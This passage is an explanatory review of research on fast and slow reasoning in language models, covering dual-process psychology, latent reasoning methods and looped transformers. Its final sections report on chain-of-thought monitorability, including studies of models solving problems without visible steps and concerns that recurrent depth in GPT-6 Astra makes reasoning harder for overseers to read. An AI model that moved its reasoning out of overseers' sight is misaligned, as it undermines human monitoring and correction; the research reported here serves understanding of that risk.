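Ziabari and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in three ways. The analytical models gave lower probabilities to the tokens they wrote on all three types of task, and used more words such as "might" and "possibly" on arithmetic and common sense. Another model, Phi-4, judged whether the opening sentences of a response gave a definite answer. On common sense, the intuitive model gave one more often, and the gap was clear by the third sentence. The models did not differ significantly on symbolic tasks, and on arithmetic the analytical model was sometimes more definite.

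The researchers suggest that uncertainty lets the analytical models explore other lines of reasoning, which would explain their better arithmetic. But these models were trained on answers that hedged ("it depends"), while the intuitive models were trained on confident assertions, so the hedging mainly shows that the training worked. To test whether hedging helps, researchers would have to vary it separately and measure accuracy.

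Another useful question is whether a model is more confident when it is right. *MER-R1* (2026) studied something similar in models that recognize emotions. Fast thinking gave more confidence to the correct emotions, while slow thinking was better at keeping confidence in incorrect ones low.

### Style and amount of thinking

The intuitive models in these experiments still write out reasoning rather than answering in fast mode. Nearly all the responses, in either style, contained up to 15 sentences of it. The original Llama was already writing steps too. Asking it for a chain of thought changed its score by less than a point on nine of the ten benchmarks, which Ziabari and colleagues attribute to earlier training on chain-of-thought data. So the experiments compare two styles of written reasoning and can't show whether a model would do better on common sense with no steps at all.

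Response lengths didn't stay exactly equal after training. When asked for a final answer, the analytical models wrote more than the intuitive ones, especially with DPO. The researchers take this as a sign that analytical models elaborate where it helps, but the extra tokens could also explain a small part of the difference in accuracy.

Each model is trained to answer in a single style, so it doesn't select a style to suit the question. The later version of the paper adds a way to combine the two styles. Both models answer every question, and a program chooses between the answers by the entropy of the generated text, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The program favors answers whose entropy is low and steady, and it worked best when it gave steadiness somewhat more weight than level. Ziabari and colleagues report that the combination did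 better on nearly all the benchmarks.

This method chooses between two finished answers rather than judging in advance how much thought a question needs, and the paper acknowledges that this doubles the computation and memory required. The gain may also have little to do with intuition and analysis, because picking the more confident of two answers can help even when both come from the same model. A good control would apply the same rule to two answers in one style. The researchers also chose the weighting that scored best on the benchmarks themselves, which tends to overstate how well a method would do on new questions.

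The study shows that preference training on a small set of everyday questions can shift a model's style of reasoning, and that the change carries over to arithmetic. It also supports a weaker claim that training a model to be more analytical can hurt its common sense. It is unknown whether either result holds for current models. The study tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small and came out before reasoning models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a model trained to think at length.

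### Later experiments

*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) later varied the amount of thinking more directly, by averaging the weights of a model that answers right away with those of one that thinks at length, in different proportions. A larger share of the thinking model generally brought higher accuracy on reasoning tasks and longer responses, but both changed slowly while that share was small. Ziabari and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady change when they mixed training answers. Some blends beat the thinking model while using fewer tokens, which suggests that the best model may be a blend of the two.

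*The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) applied the same technique to differences in reasoning style. It blended a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on questions with free-form answers. As the blend moved toward the free-form model, the share of responses that reasoned from the details upward fell from nearly 85% to about 15% on a set of mathematics problems. The changes were smaller on graduate-level science questions. The format of the training data can therefore affect how a model reasons, even when the training isn't intended to teach a style.

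In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) blended a fast and a slow model in proportions that depended on the question. The blend was more accurate than the slow model alone on five mathematics benchmarks. The researchers argue that training both modes into one model makes them interfere with each other, and that response length is a result of how the model reasons, not its cause. If so, matching the lengths of the training answers was a reasonable way to isolate style. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* adjusts a model's thinking speed internally, without retraining it.

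Preference training can also change how much a model thinks. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that an earlier stage of training had damaged an 8-billion-parameter model, which then wrote no reasoning in 64.5% of its responses. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of responses that differed more in their reasoning than in their final answers. It began to write reasoning again and regained part of its lost accuracy on benchmarks. These pairs could target the presence and quality of reasoning, unlike the length-matched answers about workouts and seafood restaurants.

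*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) supports the idea that the two modes have different strengths. It studied reward models, which score other models' responses. Slow reasoning corrected many of the fast mode's mistakes, but fast judgment was right in some cases where slow reasoning failed. The system would have scored much higher if it had always chosen the better mode for each case. But part of that gap is unavoidable, because any two imperfect judges will sometimes be wrong on different cases, even if they use the same mode.

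Later papers tend to cite the commonsense result by Ziabari and colleagues without reporting how large the gains were. *System1-Arena* (2026), for example, summarizes it as faster responses performing better on commonsense tasks. Most of the gains were about a point or less, and they came from models trained on intuitive answers that were about as long as the analytical ones.

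## Do language models think fast and slow as people do?

Language models resemble people in some ways. Some older models fell for the same trick questions as people when they answered directly, and reasoning models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. But psychologists disagree about whether human thinking comes in two types, and they haven't settled how people decide when to think harder. A language model also uses the same network for fast and slow answers, repeating the same operation more times for the slow ones.

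### Two types of thinking

In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes a quick System 1 that constantly supplies impressions and first answers, and an effortful System 2 that usually accepts them with little checking. He presents the two systems as characters in a story and warns that neither is a separate part of the brain.

His account belongs to a family of dual-process theories. Many versions list many paired features, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, or biased and correct. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) uses a much shorter definition. In it, Type 2 thinking requires working memory, which lets a person hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a short time. Type 2 thinking also lets people reason about things they don't believe. Type 1 thinking doesn't need working memory and runs automatically once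 triggered. It supplies a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 thinking intervenes.

Under this definition, the two types usually differ in speed and correctness, but they don't have to. An experienced doctor may correctly recognize a disease at a glance, and a person can deliberate for an hour with the wrong formula. So a quick wrong answer from a language model isn't enough to show that it has anything like Type 1 thinking.

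### Do the features go together?

The psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh challenged the whole division of thinking into two types in 2018. They considered whether mental processes are intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient. These four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and a two-type theory requires most processes to fall into just two of those combinations. They argued that nobody had shown this.

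*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* explains that the bat-and-ball problem, the best-known example of System 1, combines a feature of each system. People can't control which answer comes to mind first, and no experiment has made them think of 8 cents instead of 10. But the process is also intentional, because 10 cents comes to mind only if a person is trying to solve the problem.

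In the exchange that includes *The Insidious Number Two*, Pennycook (2018) and four other defenders, including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, objected that dual-process theorists had already rejected the version under attack. A definition based on working memory avoids the problem because the other features no longer have to occur together, but it predicts less. It doesn't imply that a person using working memory will be slow or right. Another commentary, *Only One?* (2013), argues that the model Evans and Stanovich defend looks much like a single-process theory.

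De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (2023), questions a different assumption, that some answers can come only from deliberation. In some experiments, people first answer under a deadline while holding a pattern in memory, then get time to reconsider. Those who end up with the right answer often gave it the first time. Frederick's answer sheets, with 10 cents crossed out beside 5 cents, show that other people do correct themselves, so there seem to be at least two ways to reach the right answer.

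### What makes people stop and think?

People are not very good at shifting between quick and careful thinking as a task requires, though Ziabari and colleagues say this ability distinguishes them from language models. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, more than half the human answers were the tempting wrong ones, although the arithmetic was easy. Those questions exaggerate the problem because they are meant to mislead, and Hagendorff and colleagues themselves call them a "hostile" test environment. Still, a person who was good at judging when to think carefully would have done so on questions like these.

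De Neys argues that the leading explanations of how people switch from intuition to deliberation don't work. Suppose intuition can produce only the answer 10 cents, and only deliberation can produce 5 cents. Before deliberating, a person has no reason to start, because nothing conflicts with 10 cents. If they have to deliberate to discover that they should, they have already made the effort that a good switch would save.

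He proposes instead that intuition can produce several answers of different strengths. A person might feel a strong pull toward 10 cents and a weaker sense that it doesn't fit "a dollar more". When the two are close in strength, the person feels uncertain and deliberates until one is clearly ahead. This removes the circularity, but the proposal is a sketch and doesn't explain where the strengths come from.

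The neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan had proposed a more exact rule for simpler choices in 2005. A rat has two ways to decide whether to press a lever. It can rely on habit, which is a stored value for pressing learned from past rewards, or it can plan by working out what pressing leads to and how good that outcome is now. In their model, each method has an estimate of its uncertainty, and the less uncertain one controls the action.

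Planning is more accurate early on because it makes better use of a few experiences. Habit needs many trials to become reliable, but planning has errors that practice doesn't remove. Suppose, for example, that the typical error after n trials is 10/√n for habit and 4/√n + 1 for planning. After 25 trials the errors are 2.0 and 1.8, so the rat plans. After 100 trials they are 1.0 and 1.4, so the rat acts from habit. This fits the known finding that after moderate training, rats stop pressing a lever for food that researchers have made unpleasant to them, but after long training they often keep pressing.

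The rule gives a precise account of when extra thought is worthwhile, and researchers have trained models with related rules that weigh accuracy against the computation used. But it concerns actions that an animal has repeated many times. A person seeing the bat-and-ball question for the first time has no such history to use in estimating uncertainty.

### Hurrying without skipping steps

If people stop deliberating when rushed, they should do no better than guessing on questions that have no intuitive answer. *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) tested this with a chain of five colored lights, in which each light either always matched its neighbor or always did the opposite. Each light was equally likely to be on or off, so no shortcut could beat guessing. Participants learned the links between neighbors and then predicted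 one light from another, up to four links away. One group of 81 had five seconds per question, and another group of 81 had no time limit.

Hurrying people lowered their accuracy at every distance, including on the neighbors they had practiced, where the drop was slightly larger. The researchers had expected the hurried group to do nearly as well as the other group on neighbors but to drop to about 50% on distant lights.

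These results fit a single method that both groups followed link by link, with more mistakes per link in the hurried group. If p is the chance of getting a link wrong, the accuracy over n links is

[1 + (1 − 2p)^n] / 2.

The formula allows for two mistakes canceling out, since each one turns "on" into "off" or the reverse. When p is 0.1, accuracy is 90% over one link, 82% over two and 70% over four. When p is 0.25, the figures are 75%, 63% and 53%.

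Prystawski and Goodman also trained small eight-layer transformers on pairs of neighboring lights and had them work along the chain one light at a time. They imitated a person in a hurry by taking each prediction from an earlier layer. Predictions from layer 4 gave a pattern like the hurried group's, and those from layer 6 gave one like the other group's.

The experiment doesn't refute dual-process theory, because it left out the tempting shortcuts that the theory was meant to explain. The researchers add that people might have reasoned carefully and run out of time. Late answers also counted as wrong, which would lower the hurried group's score even if each link was as reliable as before.

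If their account is right, though, people can speed up by taking the same steps less carefully. This differs from a standard language model's fast mode, which leaves out the written steps but still runs all the model's layers for every token.

### Trick questions

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave trick questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The smallest models mostly gave answers that missed the point, such as "a lot". The tempting wrong answer made up less than 5% of the replies from early models, 21% from a mid-sized GPT-3 and 70% to 90% from the largest versions of GPT-3. Apparently, a model had to be able to follow the question before the trick could work on it. The share of tempting wrong answers then fell to 15% for ChatGPT-3.5 and zero for ChatGPT-4.

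Written steps can't fully explain this improvement, since both ChatGPT models did nearly as well without them. The researchers compare the models to a person who has developed good intuitions by seeing many similar puzzles. To test the idea, they put solved puzzles in GPT-3's prompt. Its accuracy on questions about doubling rose from 12% to 92% after seven examples, and on bat-and-ball questions from 0% to 78% after 30.

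But puzzles of the same type are also solved the same way. The answer to every doubling question is the total time minus one unit, and GPT-3 could have picked up that rule from the examples without reasoning about doubling. A better test would include similar-looking questions where the tempting answer is right.

The study's other questions are harder to solve with a formula because each contains a different false assumption, as in a question about which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid (the church is in Barcelona). GPT-3 accepted the false assumption 72% of the time, although it could give the relevant fact when asked for it separately. People accepted it 64% of the time. ChatGPT-4 noticed the error in 88% of the questions and people in 26%, and the ChatGPT models mostly noticed errors without writing out steps. This is better evidence that a model's direct answers can improve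 in general, not only on a familiar kind of puzzle.

These models are now old, and the researchers put the questions online, so the models' successors may have seen them. Jev's 99% on the mathematical questions could therefore be partly due to memory.

### Response times and reasoning length

If written reasoning is like human deliberation, models should write more on questions that take people longer. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models the same problems, which were of seven types, then timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens. Arithmetic took the least effort for both. ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one, took the most. An earlier version of the study, *The cost of thinking is similar between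 large reasoning models and humans*, reported a match between human and model effort in four areas of reasoning.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the average correlation between human response times and the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 0.57 among problems of the same type, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Between types, the correlation was 0.97, but it comes from only seven averages, and large differences between arithmetic and grid puzzles are easier to match than small differences between two sums.

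Some of the match between people's thinking time and models' reasoning tokens might come from the time people spend reading. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inference to the best explanation, question length had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the relationship between thinking time and reasoning tokens was still highly significant for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

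Hu and Wang also summarize three critical replies to de Varda and colleagues. Vankov and colleagues found that changing the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B hardly affected accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote a lot even about 2 + 2. They suspected that reasoning length is a pattern learned in training. Y. Hu argued that the reasoning text may help a model produce later tokens without recording how it solves the problem. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues maintained that the match between models and people is real but accepted that it doesn't show they use the same method.

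Hu and Wang's results count against the idea that length is just habit. People took significantly longer over sums that involve carrying when the numbers were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern. Hu and Wang also report that the match between people and models stayed the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. That is weaker evidence, since the setting barely changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic.

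Matching averages can hide differences in how people and models deal with failure. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models wrote more when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of people's failed attempts typically involved 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Wang found a similar contrast in a test of intuitive reasoning, but it was less clear in a test of relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight mistakes. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the study compares different models' attempts and can't show how one model's successes differ from its own failures on the same puzzle.

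Models also differ from people on other tasks. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested visual search, which means finding an object among others, and found that one model's effort rose gradually where another's accuracy suddenly collapsed. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes tests that joined two problems into one. The effort should have been roughly the sum of the effort for each part, but every model tested was far from that total.

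A language model can predict human response times without writing out its reasoning. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) used Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments. People tended to take longer when Centaur spread its probability more evenly over the possible responses, and this measure predicted their times better than existing cognitive models did. Reasoning length may therefore track human response times because both reflect how difficult a question is, regardless of how the person or the model solves it.

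### Knowledge and reasoning

Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, borrowed dual-process theory to separate what a model knows from how well it reasons. They had 15 open models answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU twice, once immediately and once after written reasoning. They treat the immediate score as a measure of knowledge and the change in score as a measure of reasoning. For each model,

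change = (share wrong at first × correction rate) − (share right at first × spoiling rate).

Qwen 7B's immediate answers were right 67.8% of the time. Reasoning corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers (the correction rate) and turned 11.4% of its right answers wrong (the spoiling rate). The corrections raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and the spoiled answers lowered it by 7.7, for a net gain of about 4 points.

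The gains varied widely by subject. The table gives the average change in percentage points for all 15 models and the change for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

| Subject | All 15 models | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 | +22.7 |
| Physics | +11.5 | +16.9 |
| Chemistry | +8.6 | +12.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | +10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | +4.1 |
| Political science | −3.0 | −1.5 |

The researchers argue that the losses occur because reasoning can't supply a missing fact and may introduce new errors. QwQ's gains in law and history suggest that the losses aren't inherent to those subjects, and that training a model to reason can help.

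Larger models mainly avoided spoiling good answers. Llama 1B spoiled 52.6% of its right answers and Llama 70B only 7.2%, while the correction rate rose just from 29.4% to 38.1%. Since each question has four options, a random second guess would correct 25% of the wrong answers, so the smallest Llama did little better than chance at correcting itself. Size also improved immediate answers much more than it improved the gain from reasoning. From Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 32B, the immediate score rose by 25.6 points, while the change due to reasoning went from −3.9 to +1.5. (The paper's conclusion has this the other way round, but its figures agree with its abstract.)

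The experiment usefully compares fast and slow modes, but it doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning. A model that answers a mathematics question immediately may have done some calculation in its forward pass. Written steps can also help a model recall facts. For example, a model asked about the climate of France's capital can write that the capital is Paris, which helps it recall the city's climate.

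Yang and colleagues also report that a network's lower layers behave similarly in both modes while its higher layers differ. They infer that knowledge is mostly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the higher layers would probably differ anyway, because they are closer to the choice of the next token, and a prompt that asks for an immediate answer calls for different tokens than one that asks for an explanation.

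### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers don't agree on which part of an AI system corresponds to System 2. Li, Zhang and colleagues liken reasoning models to it, while Hagendorff and colleagues see something resembling it in any written chain of thought. Riedmiller's *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (2025) identifies all neural networks with System 1 and symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, with System 2. This division is hard to defend as a limit in principle, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any program that runs in polynomial time. It makes more sense as a claim about how reliably trained networks follow rules.

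A language model uses the same weights to produce a direct answer and every token of its reasoning, and people may work similarly. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* proposes that slow thinking consists of quick processes linked through working memory. On that view, a chain of thought is a fairly good analogy for deliberation, with the text serving as the memory.

A language model can use its text as a much larger working memory than people have. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, while a model can refer back to thousands of tokens, including the whole question, even in fast mode. Evans and Stanovich's definition depends on working memory being scarce, as it is in people, so it doesn't apply neatly to a system whose main constraint is the cost of running it.

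A direct answer also doesn't have to come from a crude rule of thumb. For example, a network with many layers can combine several cup swaps in one pass. When researchers call a model's answer "intuitive", they usually mean that it matches the mistake people make, whatever computation produced it.

The steps a model writes may not be what produced its answer. De Varda points out that reasoning text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and thinks the actual computation probably happens in a more abstract form inside the network. People's explanations of their own thinking can also be unreliable. That is a reason to be cautious about both kinds of explanation, but it doesn't mean that models and people think in the same way.

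### What the comparison predicts

Dual-process theory is most useful for suggesting experiments. It implies that extra thought should weaken the pull of a tempting option, and this is partly true of models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that more reasoning effort made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as selecting one option in advance. The extra effort was expensive, though. For GPT-5 in one setting, even low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, gave people and models a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion, and found that extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions. Human failures can also point to tasks where deliberation hurts models, such as the hidden grammars.

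Comparing models to people is a poor guide to whether a particular model's direct answer will be wrong, since GPT-3 fell for trick questions more often than people did and ChatGPT-4 less often. The comparison also gives no reason to expect that models write more on attempts that fail, while people often give up. Developers who want a model to choose between fast and slow answering can't simply copy how people choose, because psychologists are still trying to work that out.

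## Can a model reason without writing its steps?

A language model can do some reasoning without writing its steps, and the best models of 2026 can do far more of it than earlier ones. Researchers call this *latent reasoning* because the intermediate results stay in the network's internal numbers. They have also built networks that do extra latent computation before each token or before the answer. On school mathematics, small models that reason this way come close to models that write out their steps, but don't yet match them.

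### Where text is narrow

Each token a model writes from a vocabulary of about 131,000 can carry at most 17 bits of information, because 2^17 is 131,072. A token carries that much only when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A choice between two equally likely tokens carries one bit, and a token that was almost certain carries close to none.

The internal state the model uses to pick a token is a list of thousands of numbers. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. This comparison exaggerates how much information is lost, since much of the list may be redundant or useless for the next step. To follow a ball under five cups, for example, a model needs to pass on only the number of a cup, which fits in one token.

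The model also keeps the rest of the list. Through attention, it can read the internal states of earlier tokens while it processes later ones. But each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so a result can never move down the network. If layer 30 computes a result at one token, layers 31 and above can use it at every later token, but layers 1 to 30 can't. No layer sits above the top one, so the top layer's result affects later tokens only through the token the software picks, which enters the network at the bottom.

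Suppose an 80-layer network follows the ball through one swap per layer and then writes a dot. The dot doesn't record where the ball is, so the next pass can't start from the 81st swap. Its upper layers can read the ball's position after, say, 40 swaps, but they still get no further than the 80th. A thousand dots would let the network do more calculations in parallel, but no chain of dependent calculations could be longer than 80 layers. If the network writes the number of the cup holding the ball instead of a dot, the next pass can start from the 81st swap.

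Researchers have tried three ways around this restriction. They have trained models to do familiar steps within their existing layers, fed the top layer's state back in as the next input, and run the same layers several times before the model writes a token.

### Fitting familiar steps into the layers

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained models to answer without writing out their working. They began with a model that wrote out all of its working. They then removed a little of the working from the start of each training example, trained the model until it had adapted, and repeated this until only the answer was left. At each stage, the model had to do slightly more of the calculation internally.

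With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The same model trained on the answers alone from the start couldn't get beyond four-digit numbers. It therefore had enough layers for the longer problems, but training on answers alone hadn't taught it to use them. Mistral 7B, a larger model, reached just over 50% on the GSM8K word problems without writing steps, though it still did better when it wrote them.

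Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta removed the steps all at once in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). As The Decoder explains, they ran a slow method on a large set of questions, filtered the answers (for example, by keeping only consistent ones), and trained the model to give those answers directly. They tried this with four slow methods on five types of task. It worked for Rephrase and Respond, in which a model restates the question before answering, and for System 2 Attention, which is meant to keep irrelevant or biased remarks in the prompt from swaying the model. The retrained models did about as well as the slow methods with far fewer tokens. It failed for chains of thought on complex mathematics, and the researchers suspected that some tasks are too complex to answer in one go.

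This pattern makes sense if steps help mainly by adding sequential computation. To ignore a biased remark, a model has to read the prompt differently, which attention can do for all the words at once, but a mathematics problem often needs one result before the next calculation can start. Yet Deng and colleagues showed that a model can learn to do at least some word problems internally. They may have succeeded where Yu and colleagues failed because only they removed the steps gradually, but the two teams also used different models and data.

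Both methods teach a model only what it has practiced. Training on multiplication, for example, should not make it better at planning a trip. Both also leave the number of layers unchanged, so no amount of training will let the model do a calculation that needs more sequential steps than its layers can perform.

### Feeding internal states back in

A model can continue computing after its last layer if it reuses that layer's whole state as its next input instead of turning it into a token. Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called Coconut, in 2024. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes the general procedure. The model reads the question and then a marker that opens its thinking. The final state at each position then becomes the input at the next position, replacing the numbers that would normally represent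 a written token. After a small number of these internal steps, a second marker closes the thinking and the model writes its answer as usual.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a method called Coconut, which starts from written solutions and replaces the written steps with internal ones, a stage at a time. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for the same model with written steps and 16.5% with no steps. Coconut did better than written steps on ProsQA, an artificial logic test, scoring 97.0% compared with 77.5%.

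A ProsQA question gives the model many statements of the form "every A is a B" and asks which of two conclusions follows. The model has to find a path from the starting category to one of the conclusions, and many paths are dead ends. If a category leads to three others, a written step has to name one of them, and a model that can't tell where each one leads will often name the wrong one. An internal state can give some weight to all three, and the model can drop the dead ends later. The researchers found signs of this kind of search in Coconut's states.

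This is some of the best evidence that text can restrict reasoning, but the test favored Coconut. The written solutions used for training contained only the correct path, so the text-writing model never saw an example of trying one branch and going back. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 routinely backtrack in text. This takes more tokens than holding several branches in a single state, but it lets them abandon their first choice.

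The comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, from August 2026, uses two newer methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. In CODI, one network acts as both a teacher that writes out steps and a student that uses internal states instead. The student is trained to give the right answer and to match the teacher's internal numbers at the colon just before the answer. SIM-CoT adds a small decoder trained to reconstruct the first written step from the first internal state, the second step from the second state, and so on, so that each state represents a different step. All the models are versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, tested on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions.

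| How the model was trained to answer | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| With written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| With internal steps (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| With internal steps (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |

On the word problems, internal steps gave more than 80% of the benefit of written ones. The remaining gap of about six points, or roughly 80 of the 1,319 test questions, is too large to be chance. The written steps were very short. For a problem about how long John takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day, they were 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60. Current reasoning models write much more and check their work, so internal steps might fall further behind them.

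On ECQA the model did best with no steps at all, which fits the finding by Sprague and colleagues that steps rarely help with common sense. The written steps in training were facts that support the correct option. A model trained on them may start by writing a fact that favors the wrong option, which then influences the tokens that follow. Internal steps hurt performance less than written ones, but they still wasted computation on these questions.

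Internal steps are also harder to train. When a training example contains written steps, the network can process them all in parallel, because the text is already there. Each internal state has to be computed from the one before it, so training must go through them in order. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because DeepSeek's method needs many different chains for the same question. Written chains differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. Internal states are computed without that random choice, so they would be the same every time unless researchers added randomness in some other way. Nye and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that text has the advantage of rounding each step to a definite value. Internal states aren't rounded, so small errors might build up.

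### Running the same layers again

In a network with *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, the state goes back to the bottom before the model has written anything. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the arithmetic. If a network runs some layers once and loops the others T times, its effective depth is

fixed layers + T × looped layers.

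Ouro-2.6B, a model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs the whole stack four times, for an effective depth of 192. Huginn, a model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, loops only its middle layers. It has two layers at the start, four in the loop and two at the end, so 32 loops give it an effective depth of 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132.

Looping adds depth without adding parameters, but it adds computation. Running 48 layers four times takes about as much computation per token as running 192 different layers once. Any saving comes from needing less memory for the parameters, matching the performance of a larger model, or writing fewer tokens.

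Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that Huginn could work with different amounts of computation afterward. Its scores rose with more loops, especially on mathematics, though they leveled off sooner on easy tasks than on hard ones. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, but with the most loops it used as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. It is still weak by current standards. Wang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K and found that its reasoning was limited and that it didn't reliably follow instructions.

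Ouro is a more capable looped model. Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. In controlled experiments, they found that looping didn't help a model store more facts but did help it combine the facts it had. The question about the climate of France's capital shows why this might be. In an ordinary network, one layer may work out that the capital is Paris, and a higher layer then has to retrieve the climate of Paris. If the network stores that fact in a lower layer, the higher layer can't reach it. A looped network passes through the lower layers again, so it has another chance to retrieve the fact.

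Using more loops than in training seems to do little for Ouro. Wang and colleagues ran it with four loops, its default, and also with six and eight. On most tasks its accuracy stayed about the same, although eight loops took twice as much computation as four. With two loops, it often repeated itself on hard questions. Zhu and colleagues designed Ouro to stop looping early on easy tokens, but the software that Wang and colleagues used didn't support this, so every token went through all the loops.

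In theory, looping is powerful if the number of loops can grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can recognize every regular language. That includes the game with five cups. The transformer can combine the swaps in pairs, so doubling the number of swaps adds only one more round of combining, which takes a fixed number of extra layers. A model that writes its steps usually needs one token per swap. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that such a transformer can decide whether a route exists between two points on a map, if it has enough blank tokens to use as workspace.

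A network that always runs four loops gets none of this benefit in the limit. Its depth is larger but still fixed, so it can solve only problems in TC0, like any other transformer that answers in one pass. Looping also doesn't let the model pass more information from one token to the next, because the final state still affects later tokens only through the token the model writes. This may be why the reasoning versions of Ouro also write a chain of thought. In practice, recurrent depth lets a model do more computation between tokens, and the model can still use text to carry results further.

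### What current models do unaided

Most models in everyday use do some latent reasoning when they have to answer at once, although they were not designed for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how much in tests on models before their release, and published the results on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The earlier models in the tests managed only problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

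That is nearly a sevenfold increase, but both figures estimate how hard the problems are, not how many steps the model carried out. A student might take half an hour to find the right idea and five minutes to do the calculation. A model that recognizes the idea immediately only has to do the calculation, and it may be able to do much of that in parallel. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's fast mode can only produce a first guess. In two other tests from 2026, which Wang and colleagues cite, Astra also solved complex problems without a chain of thought and did well on questions that combine several facts.

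OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the cause. The researchers, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower *perplexity*, and that some changes to the network's design help too. A base model is a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

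perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

One plausible reason for the link is that books and web pages often state a result without the working. A model can predict such a result well only if it can work it out or remember it in one pass, so getting better at prediction means getting better at some calculations in fast mode. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have better training data, so a correlation across models doesn't show that every way of lowering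 perplexity would have the same effect.

If the link holds, developers would get more latent reasoning without aiming for it. They spend heavily to make base models predict text better, and this would also produce models that need fewer written steps.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is also the first leading model widely reported to use recurrent depth. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported this at the start of September 2026, just before the model came out. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the network. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticized The Information for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of recurrent depth so that people could still read the model's reasoning.

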